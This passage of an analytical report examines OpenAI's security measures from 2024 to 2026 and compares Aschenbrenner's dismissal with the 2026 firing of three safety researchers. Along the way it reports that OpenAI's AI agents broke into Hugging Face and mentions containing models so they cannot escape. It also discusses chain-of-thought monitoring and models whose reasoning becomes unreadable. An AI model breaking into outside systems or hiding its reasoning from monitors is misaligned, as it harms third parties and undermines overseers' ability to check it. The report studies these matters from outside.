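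OpenAI had a security programme while Aschenbrenner worked there. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, a company post of 3 May 2024, lists voluntary commitments to the White House, a grant programme, outside audits and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous model capabilities.

The grants went to outside researchers. According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), the company funded 28 projects in the programme's first two years, on subjects such as secure code and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). The work was useful, but it would not have stopped anyone from copying GPT-4's weights.

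OpenAI also paid outsiders who reported flaws in its systems. In March 2025 it raised the maximum reward per report from $20,000 to $100,000. The old maximum looks low for a company with so much to lose, though it is a poor guide to OpenAI's total security spending.

The Preparedness Framework came closest to the memo's subject. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to harden its security against theft by the time a model reached the "high" risk level, but it set no dates. Because defences against a state take years to build, OpenAI would have to start long before such a model existed to keep that promise.

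Some employees were worried about security before Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff were raising concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employees went to top leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily.

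This is close to Aschenbrenner's complaint, and he could be one of the five anonymous people. But he had not yet joined OpenAI in 2022, so the earliest warnings came from others.

The five also criticized OpenAI for keeping most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code storage service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain the model weights. This reply addresses the complaint about weights better than the one about algorithmic secrets. One of the five agreed with OpenAI that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

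### The steps from May 2024

The table lists OpenAI's main known security measures after the dismissal and compares them with the memo's complaint.

| Date | Step | What it mainly protects | Against whom | Does it answer the memo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Plan for future data centres | Weights | Skilled hackers, data-centre staff | It accepts the problem, but mostly proposes research |
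| June 2024 | Published controls on research computers | Weights, some algorithmic secrets | Hackers, employees | Partly |
| May–June 2024 | Safety and Security Committee; Nakasone joins the board | Nothing directly | – | It gives directors more expertise for judging such a warning |
| March 2025 | Larger rewards for reporting flaws; constant simulated attacks | Customer data, company systems, research | Mostly outside hackers | Partly |
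| By July 2025 | Limits on who may know about a project; staff vetting; offline computers | Algorithmic secrets, weights | Spies, rivals, employees | Yes, more directly than earlier steps |
| From August 2025 | Security staff from the FBI and CIA | Offices, people, secrets | Spies, employees | Yes |
| August 2026 | A quarter of production engineers move to security | Internal systems | Not stated | Yes, on resources |
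| August 2026 | Stronger isolation of models under test | Other organisations | OpenAI's own models | Hardly |

### The two posts of spring 2024

OpenAI published its May 2024 post within weeks of dismissing Aschenbrenner, and much of it resembled his own arguments. The company called AI "the most strategic and sought after technology of our time" and wrote that sophisticated attackers with strategic aims were pursuing it.

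The post explained that model weights are unusually hard to guard because they are useful mostly when they are online, on computers that answer users' requests or train new models. Anyone who breaks into those computers may be able to take the weights. The owner of a cryptocurrency fortune, by contrast, can keep the keys on a device that never connects to the internet.

OpenAI proposed six kinds of protection, and three of them deal directly with theft:

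- **Encryption that reaches the chip.** The weights would stay encrypted until they reached the processor that runs the model, and only approved processors could decrypt them. A thief who copied the files from storage would have nothing usable.
- **Isolation.** The most sensitive work would run on systems cut off from the internet. The engineers of the cloud company that owns the computers would have no way to reach the weights either.
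- **Guarded data centres.** OpenAI mentioned fortification, rules requiring two people for sensitive tasks, and remote switches that could wipe the data after an intrusion.

The other three were audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and continued research into how the protections might fail. A month later, in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also called for heavily guarded data centres cut off from outside networks. OpenAI was more cautious about complete isolation, because a service like ChatGPT has to stay connected.

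But the post was mostly a plan. OpenAI wrote that these measures would need research and investment, and that encryption for AI chips was only just reaching the market. It has since advertised for a specialist in secure hardware (*Hardware Platform Security Architect*), so it did pursue the idea, but the listing does not show how far the work has got.

OpenAI published *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* on 5 June 2024, the day after Patel released the interview. It described security controls the company was already using. Employees needed approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and the permission expired after a set time. Computers in the research environment could send data only to approved internet addresses, which makes it harder to get very large files out unnoticed. An outside security firm had tested the environment by trying to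 break in.

The post's date suggests that OpenAI may have been responding to Aschenbrenner, or to the Right to Warn letter of the same week. OpenAI could not have built the controls in a day, so some of them probably existed, or were being built, while he still worked there. It did not say when it had introduced them, so they could have come before or after the memo.

The controls, if they worked, would have addressed most of the weaknesses that William Saunders later described to the Senate. He was speaking about earlier periods, so OpenAI may have already fixed the flaws he knew of. Or it may have described how the system was meant to work while flaws remained. The company also said that research sometimes required exceptions to the rules, and that it used other safeguards in those cases.

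OpenAI listed algorithmic secrets among the things it was protecting, but the measures it described in detail were for model weights and research computers. It did not discuss its messaging system, where a hacker had found the company's research in early 2023.

### The board committee and Paul Nakasone

In late May 2024, between the two posts, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board on critical decisions across all the company's projects. Its first task was to review the company's processes and safeguards within 90 days, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). Because its first members included Altman, the chief executive, the committee was poorly suited to hear complaints about his priorities. The other directors on it were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman.

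Paul Nakasone joined the board and the committee in June. He is a retired general who had led both the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic espionage, and the military's Cyber Command. He knows better than almost anyone what a foreign intelligence service can do, and he could tell whether the executives were exaggerating their defences, though a director does not protect anything by himself. After appointing him, OpenAI could hardly keep treating concern about foreign espionage as improper, as Aschenbrenner says its HR department had done the year before.

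The appointment was also useful to OpenAI because senators and former employees were criticising the company's attitude to safety at the time, and because a former NSA director reassures government customers.

### The tightening of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI said it had hired the security firm SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. Corporate systems normally include the kind of messaging service the 2023 hacker entered, so this covered a gap in what the company had described in June 2024. OpenAI also mentioned a recent campaign of deceptive emails aimed at its employees, and said it shared information about such attacks with other AI developers.

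In July 2025, the Financial Times made public the measures that best match Aschenbrenner's complaints. OpenAI had imposed stricter controls on sensitive information and vetted staff more closely, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a policy called information tenting, under which only selected employees could work with sensitive algorithms or discuss certain projects in shared spaces. One employee complained that "you either had everything or nothing", Design & Reuse reported. The company also put fingerprint scanners on some rooms and kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection.

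In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had complained that AI companies made almost no background checks and let secrets pass freely between teams. OpenAI was now doing something about both. The tenting policy also slowed researchers down, because they could not discuss problems with colleagues on other projects. Aschenbrenner had said that OpenAI refused to trade speed for security in this way.

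The reports included a rule blocking internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them, but OpenAI had already described such a rule for its research computers in June 2024.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was not responding to any particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. SiliconANGLE reported that the security work had accelerated after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, training a model on the answers of another company's model. DeepSeek cannot be the whole reason for the work, since it had already begun by then. The measures are also poorly suited to preventing distillation, because a competitor can collect ChatGPT's answers without entering the building or seeing any internal document. The episode probably made executives more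 afraid of Chinese competitors in general.

In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had also hired from the CIA, and that its offices had turnstiles and "tented spaces" for restricted work. These measures contrast sharply with Aschenbrenner's description of the HR department, though both could have existed in the same large company.

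### Warnings, incidents and resources in 2026

In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product development executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. If the figure is right, this was OpenAI's largest known shift of staff towards security. Sottiaux had also taken charge of an effort to secure the company's internal systems.

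The shift came the month after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took other measures at about that time. SecurityWeek reported that it put its largest planned training run on hold and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training for models it planned to release. It also began requiring stronger isolation for programs written by its models. These were big sacrifices for a company in a race, but they were mainly meant to contain dangerous models, whereas Aschenbrenner's memo was about preventing theft. Some measures serve both purposes, since a computer that cannot connect to the outside world is harder for a model to escape from and harder for a spy to steal from.

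OpenAI had been less willing to slow down before the incident. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly securing its newest models or monitoring them during testing. The New York Times saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

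This resembles what Aschenbrenner said about 2023 and is supported by written messages, although the employees were worried about how models behaved during tests and he was worried about spies. It also weakens any claim that the company had learned to act on warnings by 2026, since the pauses and extra engineers came only after an attack that had embarrassed it worldwide. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition was so tense.

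### The listening device

A case closer to the memo's subject became public in October 2026, when OpenAI said it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. On 13 October the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding the device. Officials said he was trying to record sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

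According to AsiaOne's report on the court filing, the engineer allegedly used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was also allegedly in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers did not respond to a request for comment. Working with a member of the royal family does not necessarily mean working for the Saudi government, so this may not have been state theft.

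Even so, the case fits Aschenbrenner's warning in that the suspect was an employee with legitimate access, the target was information that people say aloud, and foreign interest was suspected. Nobody has reported a theft of OpenAI's model weights.

The company drew a different conclusion. Elana Widmann, a spokeswoman, said its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". She had a point, because OpenAI found the device, and the charging document included surveillance video of the room. In 2023, by contrast, the executives had not reported a known hacker to the FBI. But investigators usually learn only about the spies they catch, so one catch does not show how many they missed.

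On 2 November OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint", in which outside researchers would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. The models had become good enough at hacking for the company to use them to defend itself, as it had proposed in May 2024. AsiaOne noted that the size and complexity of OpenAI's main code repository may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search it.

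### The outside assessment of December 2026

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had rated both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. That level is too low to stop a capable foreign intelligence service. Faisal (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

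Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If RAND also lacked access to OpenAI's systems, it may have missed defences that OpenAI keeps secret or weaknesses that only insiders know about. But Anthropic had admitted in August that its own protection was not good enough against state attackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard, so OpenAI probably didn't either.

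The 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gave the warning in its title but said that the task required no new fundamental science. The December rating suggests that the warning still held. Two years of spending may still have achieved something, since the levels are broad and, because attackers improve too, a company has to keep adding defences just to stay at the same level.

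The theft of OpenAI's models would also be much more dangerous now. Aschenbrenner was not very worried about the theft of GPT-4. But in August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, then its next model, might reach the "critical" level for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. In 2023 it had promised to have hardened its security by the time a model reached the lower "high" level. Going by the December assessment, its defences were still too weak to stop a determined state from stealing a model like Astra.

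Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match what they said about the risks. She thought they could do much more and that the government should require them to. Aschenbrenner had made a similar complaint about OpenAI two and a half years earlier.

### What else could explain the improvements

OpenAI had good reasons to improve its security apart from the memo. Its technology had become far more valuable. By July 2025 private investors valued the company at nearly $300 billion, City AM reported, and it has since been planning to sell shares to the public. A theft that let a competitor catch up would reduce that value.

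OpenAI also had reason to guard against competitors. In September 2026 it said it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign, and it blamed part of the campaign on people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

Governments were also becoming OpenAI's customers and partners. In *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, an undated paper on its plans to build AI infrastructure abroad, OpenAI promised protection against spies among its staff and tight control over access to its models. It said it was talking to the American officials who oversee export controls, so good security was partly a condition of doing business abroad.

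Other companies took similar steps, which is the best evidence that outside pressures mattered. Constantin reported that Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its staff, and that Meta had closed its main AI building to most of its other employees. Neither company had received Aschenbrenner's memo, so OpenAI would probably have introduced some version of its 2025 controls without it.

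The memo could still have had an effect in 2023. Aschenbrenner believed that the board had pressed the executives about security after receiving it, and OpenAI had working controls on its research computers by June 2024. Executives could have resented the memo and warned its author but still fixed some of what he complained about. Only OpenAI's internal records from those months could show whether they did. The later spending doesn't show that they heeded him, but it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's leaders remained indifferent to theft.

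## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on AI safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three called the company's reasons pretexts and said it was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Both sides argued their case in public within days. The firings are the closest known parallel to Aschenbrenner's dismissal.

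### Their work and their outside contacts

The three shared an interest in whether people can follow a model's reasoning. Current models usually write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another program can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour, but not if the model reasons in a form that nobody can read. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their 8 October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that before joining OpenAI they had started a position paper on this problem with contributors from across the industry.

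At least two of them talked to outsiders as part of their jobs. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Balesni was also trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

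### A leak investigation that reached their phones

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, an OpenAI model said to use a design that improves its performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to the Wall Street Journal's reporting, as summarized in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

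The security team found that some of them had been sending disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs, though according to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the material concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

Writing to someone at Redwood was not suspicious in itself, because OpenAI had let Redwood's researchers examine internal records alongside METR. Disappearing messages look worse, but many careful people use them, and Sutskever had sent OpenAI's directors his complaints about Altman in a disappearing email. The messages no longer exist, so unless somebody kept copies, they can't be used to establish whether the three researchers did anything wrong.

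The three deny passing on unpublished model designs. Such designs are algorithmic secrets, the kind of information that Aschenbrenner had accused OpenAI of guarding too loosely. They also deny being The Information's source and say they do not know who was. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the story because it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unreadable designs.

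In its statements to reporters, OpenAI did not accuse the three researchers of supplying information for the article. It seems to have looked for the source of one leak and dismissed them over other things it found. The same may have happened to Aschenbrenner, since by his account investigators found the brainstorming document only after they began searching his files.

### Three separate explanations

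**Korbak** said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quoted his complaint that he got no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was making up its rules for the investigation as it went along, and he tried to follow them as they stood.

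Balesni said that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied leaking any. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and discussed his work with board members and top executives, and he understood that they supported it.

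**Wang** said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had permission to use the account for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not do so, and she could not remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking whose they were. According to the letter, when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

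Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because IT departments normally keep records of such requests and the executive would remember the conversation. If both confirmed it, dismissal would be a very severe response to a mistake the company had helped cause. OpenAI has not said whether it accepts her account. Korbak's account is harder to judge, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it too much, and only someone who knows both the conversations and his instructions could say whether he did.

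Korbak and colleagues also mentioned a rumour inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". They called it a mistaken assumption and said they had had no chance to answer it because nobody had put it to them. They did not explain what the memo was, who had supposedly shared it or with whom. No one has publicly connected the memo with the executive's inbox, and there is no sign that it has to do with Aschenbrenner's security memo.

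### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They feared that their dismissal would frighten colleagues still at OpenAI. They wrote that if conduct that was normal one month could end a career the next, everyone would be "left guessing where the line is".

They recommended that OpenAI keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They also said it should not make its models' reasoning any harder to monitor as long as it relies on such monitoring for safety. Finally, they said it should keep supporting open discussion between its safety staff and outside experts, and state clearly how employees may work with those experts.

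OpenAI responded on 9 October in a statement on X, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

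The company also gave NPR an internal memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the three went public. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. The leader also strongly endorsed the three recommendations, so OpenAI's leaders had read them before the letter appeared online.

That endorsement is in tension with the talk of clear policies, because one of the recommendations was to make the rules on outside collaboration clear. OpenAI could answer that only some of the rules were unclear. An employee may reasonably wonder how much to tell an authorised evaluator about an incident, but would hardly need guidance on whether to send unpublished model designs to a friend.

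OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluator. This wording implies that the work with the evaluator was part of the problem. Yet in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct without linking the dismissals to METR. Korbak says the link to METR was the only reason he heard. METR declined to comment.

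### Questions from Congress

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, followed with a letter to Altman on 29 October, which 19 other House Democrats signed. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

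They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. A full answer would have to address Aschenbrenner's dismissal, if only to explain why the company thinks it does not count.

Casar had written to OpenAI before, and the lawmakers complained that the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the warnings two employees had emailed to executives before the Hugging Face incident. The omission has no direct bearing on why OpenAI fired the three researchers, but it is a reason not to infer too much from what the company leaves out of its statements.

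### How the two cases compare

The accounts in the table are the dismissed employees' own unless it says otherwise.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contact at issue | Sent the brainstorming document to three researchers | Korbak: METR. Balesni: safety organisations. Wang: none in the reason she was given |
| Was it normal practice? | Yes, it happened constantly | Yes, by the working norms of the time |
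| Sensitive details removed first? | Yes, a mention of a future computing cluster | Yes, in Balesni's case |
| Approval from managers | He has not mentioned any | Part of Korbak's job; Balesni kept his managers informed |
| What investigators searched | His files at OpenAI | Personal phones and Signal chats, by press accounts |
| OpenAI's public reason | None from a named official | Mishandling sensitive information, without particulars |
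| Retaliation | OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his departure | OpenAI denied that safety concerns or speaking out were the reason |
| Earlier formal warning | Yes, for sending the security memo to directors | None reported |
| Main subject of their concerns | State theft | Readable reasoning and outside evaluation |

The 2024 and 2026 cases are most alike in how the employees defended themselves. In both, safety researchers said that they had shared material with outside experts, as their colleagues did, after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI later decided that they had shared too much. One possible explanation is that the company enforces its confidentiality rules only when it wants to get rid of somebody. Another is that safety researchers keep overestimating how much they may share, because they trust the outsiders they deal with and believe the work is urgent.

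This defence is stronger for Balesni and Korbak than for Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner decided on his own what was safe to send, while Balesni says his managers knew what he was doing, and Korbak's managers had assigned him to the contact he lost his job over. But OpenAI's written disclosure rules were more explicit by 2026, so an appeal to custom is weaker than it was for a document written in 2023.

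OpenAI's denial of retaliation is as ambiguous as the one it issued in 2024. The company may consider sending information to Greenblatt or METR a breach of confidence, while the researchers consider the same conversations safety work. Outsiders cannot tell which description fits without knowing what information was shared.

OpenAI told the public more about the 2026 dismissals than about Aschenbrenner's but, if the three researchers are right, it told them less than it had told him. Aschenbrenner says the company pointed him to the line in his document that it considered confidential. Korbak says he got no such detail, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three of them with its specific concerns.

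In 2026 OpenAI apparently dismissed three people for mishandling information without any formal warning on their records, which matters most for Aschenbrenner's claim that his own HR warning led to his dismissal. OpenAI mentioned repeated violations but did not say that anyone had cautioned the three after the first one. By then, at least, a first formal finding could be enough for dismissal, which makes it somewhat easier to believe that OpenAI would have fired Aschenbrenner for the leak alone. But the alleged offences of 2026, which may include passing on model designs, sound much more serious than sharing a line about planning for AGI, and OpenAI may have become less forgiving after two years of tightening its security.

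The 2026 case has no counterpart to Aschenbrenner's security memo. None of the three researchers says that OpenAI punished them for taking a complaint to directors. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members, and neither he nor the company has suggested that this was an offence. Perhaps executives no longer minded such contact, or minded it less when it concerned a project they supported. The 2026 dismissals are useful for judging the leak allegation against Aschenbrenner, but they are of very little use for understanding how OpenAI's leaders reacted to his memo.

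### Pavel Izmailov

OpenAI fired Pavel Izmailov in the same month as Aschenbrenner, which makes his case a closer comparison in time. The Information reported that he was accused of a leak, but almost nothing else is known about his case. It is not public whether he had shared safety material with outside researchers, complained about security or received an earlier warning.

It is therefore a mistake to count Izmailov as a second person fired for raising concerns, though an easy one to make because he had earlier worked on the superalignment team. OpenAI could equally have fired him for an ordinary leak. If Aschenbrenner had not given his interview to Patel, the public would know about as little about his case as it does about Izmailov's.

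### What commentators made of the firings

Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" as soon as they became public and said it looked as if OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), a 1 October report from the left-leaning news site Common Dreams, took its headline from his remark and quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's calls for a slowdown with "firing the very people hired to keep us safe". These reactions came a week before the three told their side, and before anyone outside the company knew what information was at issue.

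Free Press Journal explicitly linked the firings to Aschenbrenner's, as another instance of tension between safety advocacy inside OpenAI and tight control over technical information. It mentioned only his brainstorming document and left out the security memo, which makes the comparison sounder. It wrongly placed the dismissals weeks after the arrest of the engineer accused of bugging a conference room. The Justice Department announced that arrest on 13 October, when the three had already gone.

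Wang made a vaguer connection in a post that Forlini quoted, writing, "We were not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances." She may well have had Aschenbrenner in mind, but she doesn't name anyone in the quoted passage.

Charlie Bullock, LawAI's policy director, was closer to the company's side. He doubted that the law protected the three researchers, and he declined to say whether the firings were right until more was known about what they had shared and with whom. Nolan also thought it unclear whether the information had anything to do with the safety incidents OpenAI had been slow to disclose. But she found the company's position awkward, because OpenAI was punishing unapproved contact with outside safety groups just as the industry was beginning to invite those groups in.

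The best argument for OpenAI came from its employee Joshua Achiam, who said in 2024 that the company can tolerate outspoken safety staff only if they keep its secrets. This argument applies more strongly to model designs than to anything in Aschenbrenner's document. If Wang's account of the email is accurate, it would not justify firing her, because she told the executive at once and nobody has publicly accused her of passing the message on.

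### Why the comparison proves little

Two disputed episodes, involving four people and perhaps Izmailov, are too few to establish a pattern. Both also became well known because reporters learned of them and the people involved said publicly that OpenAI had treated them unfairly, so the comparison leaves out anyone who, for example, leaked a product plan, admitted it and left quietly.

A proper test would compare how often OpenAI fires people who have raised safety or security concerns with how often it fires similar employees who have not. That requires knowing how many people in each group kept their jobs. OpenAI has not published these figures or a count of people it fired for leaks unrelated to safety.

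There are some signs that OpenAI employees can usually raise concerns without losing their jobs. By the three researchers' count, 394 employees signed the petition that popularised Wang's idea of pacing. If the company routinely fired people for taking a public position on safety, it could have fired hundreds. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than writing to a director alone, so the petition is a poor guide to the risk Aschenbrenner took. The two employees who emailed executives about the testing of new models would be a better guide, but press accounts do not name them, and it is not known whether they still work at OpenAI.

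Safety researchers would probably be over-represented among people fired for leaks even if OpenAI's leaders had no hostility towards them, because they often need to consult outside experts. This gives them more opportunities to break a rule against sharing information than, for example, billing engineers have.

The result also depends on which cases one includes. A short item from the radio station KFGO earlier in 2026, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, mentions a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired after she opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Her case counts as a disputed dismissal of someone who objected to something on safety grounds, but she was not accused of leaking, and the case involved no outside researchers.

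## Rival explanations and what each would predict

Outsiders can only infer why OpenAI's leaders warned Aschenbrenner in 2023 and fired him in April 2024. Five explanations cover most of what people have suggested. More than one can be true, and the warning and the dismissal may have had different causes, since they came months apart and perhaps from different people.

| Explanation | The leaders' motive | Facts it predicts | Facts it fits badly |
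|---|---|---|---|
| Threat dismissed | They thought the danger of state theft overblown | Reluctance to pay for basic measures; the HR employee's remark about racism; the decision not to tell the FBI about the 2023 breach | Leaders who read the memo mostly called it helpful; OpenAI published its own plan against theft within weeks of firing him |
| Channel punished | They accepted the danger but objected to his going over their heads | Anger within days of his writing to the board, and none that he mentioned before; the stated ground for the warning | The remark about racism; the lawyer's questions about his views on AGI |
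| Disloyalty | They wanted to remove someone who had not backed Altman in the board crisis | The questions about loyalty and the crisis; a dismissal soon after Altman regained his board seat | His promotion a few months earlier; the warning, if it came before the crisis |
| Secrecy | They enforced confidentiality rules against what they saw as a real breach | The leak charge; Izmailov's dismissal in the same month | The small size of the leak; the charge about his policy views; the 2023 warning |
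| Difficult colleague | They were tired of working with him | The complaint that he was "unconstructive"; the minor charges added to the main one | His promotion; Sutskever's praise |

### The threat or the channel

The first two explanations matter most for judging how OpenAI treated security, and they are hard to tell apart. Daniel Kokotajlo's experience gives some support to the second. He told the New York Times, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Nobody has reported that Kokotajlo got into trouble for it. Aschenbrenner described a similar reception when he raised security with his superiors, but a very different one when he wrote to directors. We would expect this pattern if leaders tolerated criticism as long as it stayed with them.

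Jan Leike's case is a counterexample. After the release of GPT-4, he emailed members of the board to complain that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first, and no report mentions that he was warned for it. But Leike was much more senior than Aschenbrenner, which may have protected him.

OpenAI's public position gives a little support to the first explanation. CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, carried a longer version of the statement by OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois. In it she rejected Aschenbrenner's "characterizations of our security", particularly of the early-2023 breach, which she said OpenAI had "addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". But most companies would dispute public criticism of their security whatever their executives privately thought, so the statement is weak evidence of motive.

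Its dates are more useful. If Aschenbrenner joined after the board had heard about that breach, the incident that he says followed his memo was almost certainly a different one. OpenAI's leaders would then have had two recent reasons to worry about security when they reprimanded him. That makes it somewhat harder to believe that they all thought the danger was exaggerated, though the second incident may have had nothing to do with a foreign government.

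### Likelihood ratios

A fact supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the fact if explanation A is true, divided by its probability if explanation B is true. Multiplying the odds that someone gave A against B beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards:

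odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(fact if A) ÷ P(fact if B)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, however striking the fact is.

Suppose the main motive for the HR warning was either "threat dismissed" or "channel punished", and that the two are equally likely before considering the evidence. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Fact | Probability if threat dismissed | Probability if channel punished | Likelihood ratio | Chance of "threat dismissed" afterwards |
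|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR warned him for writing to the board | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 45% |
| Leaders who read the memo mostly called it helpful | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 22% |
| The HR employee called the worry about Chinese espionage racist | 20% | 10% | 2 | 36% |

The HR warning is the best-known fact in the story, but it does little to show which of the two explanations is right, because executives might well have asked HR to reprimand him whether or not they agreed with the memo. If they thought it was a false alarm, they would have been annoyed when directors started asking them about it. Even if they agreed with all of it, they would have been annoyed that a junior employee had bypassed them.

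The leaders' praise for the memo helps distinguish between the explanations, because people who consider a warning overblown don't usually call it helpful. But managers are often polite about documents they intend to ignore. If the chance of praise from leaders who dismissed the threat was 40% rather than 20%, the final probability that they dismissed it rises from 36% to 53%.

The result also depends on who the two leaders were, and Aschenbrenner did not name them. They could have been Sutskever and Leike, who ran his team. If so, their praise is almost no evidence about the executives who were angry with him, the ratio for that fact goes to about 1, and the final figure rises above 60%. A reasonable person could therefore reach either conclusion.

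The arithmetic may also count the same evidence twice, because each probability should take account of the facts already counted. For example, an HR employee who had to justify a reprimand might have used any criticism of the memo that came to mind. The remark about racism would then deserve less weight than it has in the table.

The dismissal is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders thought about foreign spies, even though Aschenbrenner had warned about theft. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking. A company afraid of theft would fire leakers, and Aschenbrenner himself complained in *Situational Awareness* that AI companies let their secrets circulate far too freely. But a company that cared only about its commercial rivals would fire leakers as well.

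### Loyalty, secrecy and temperament

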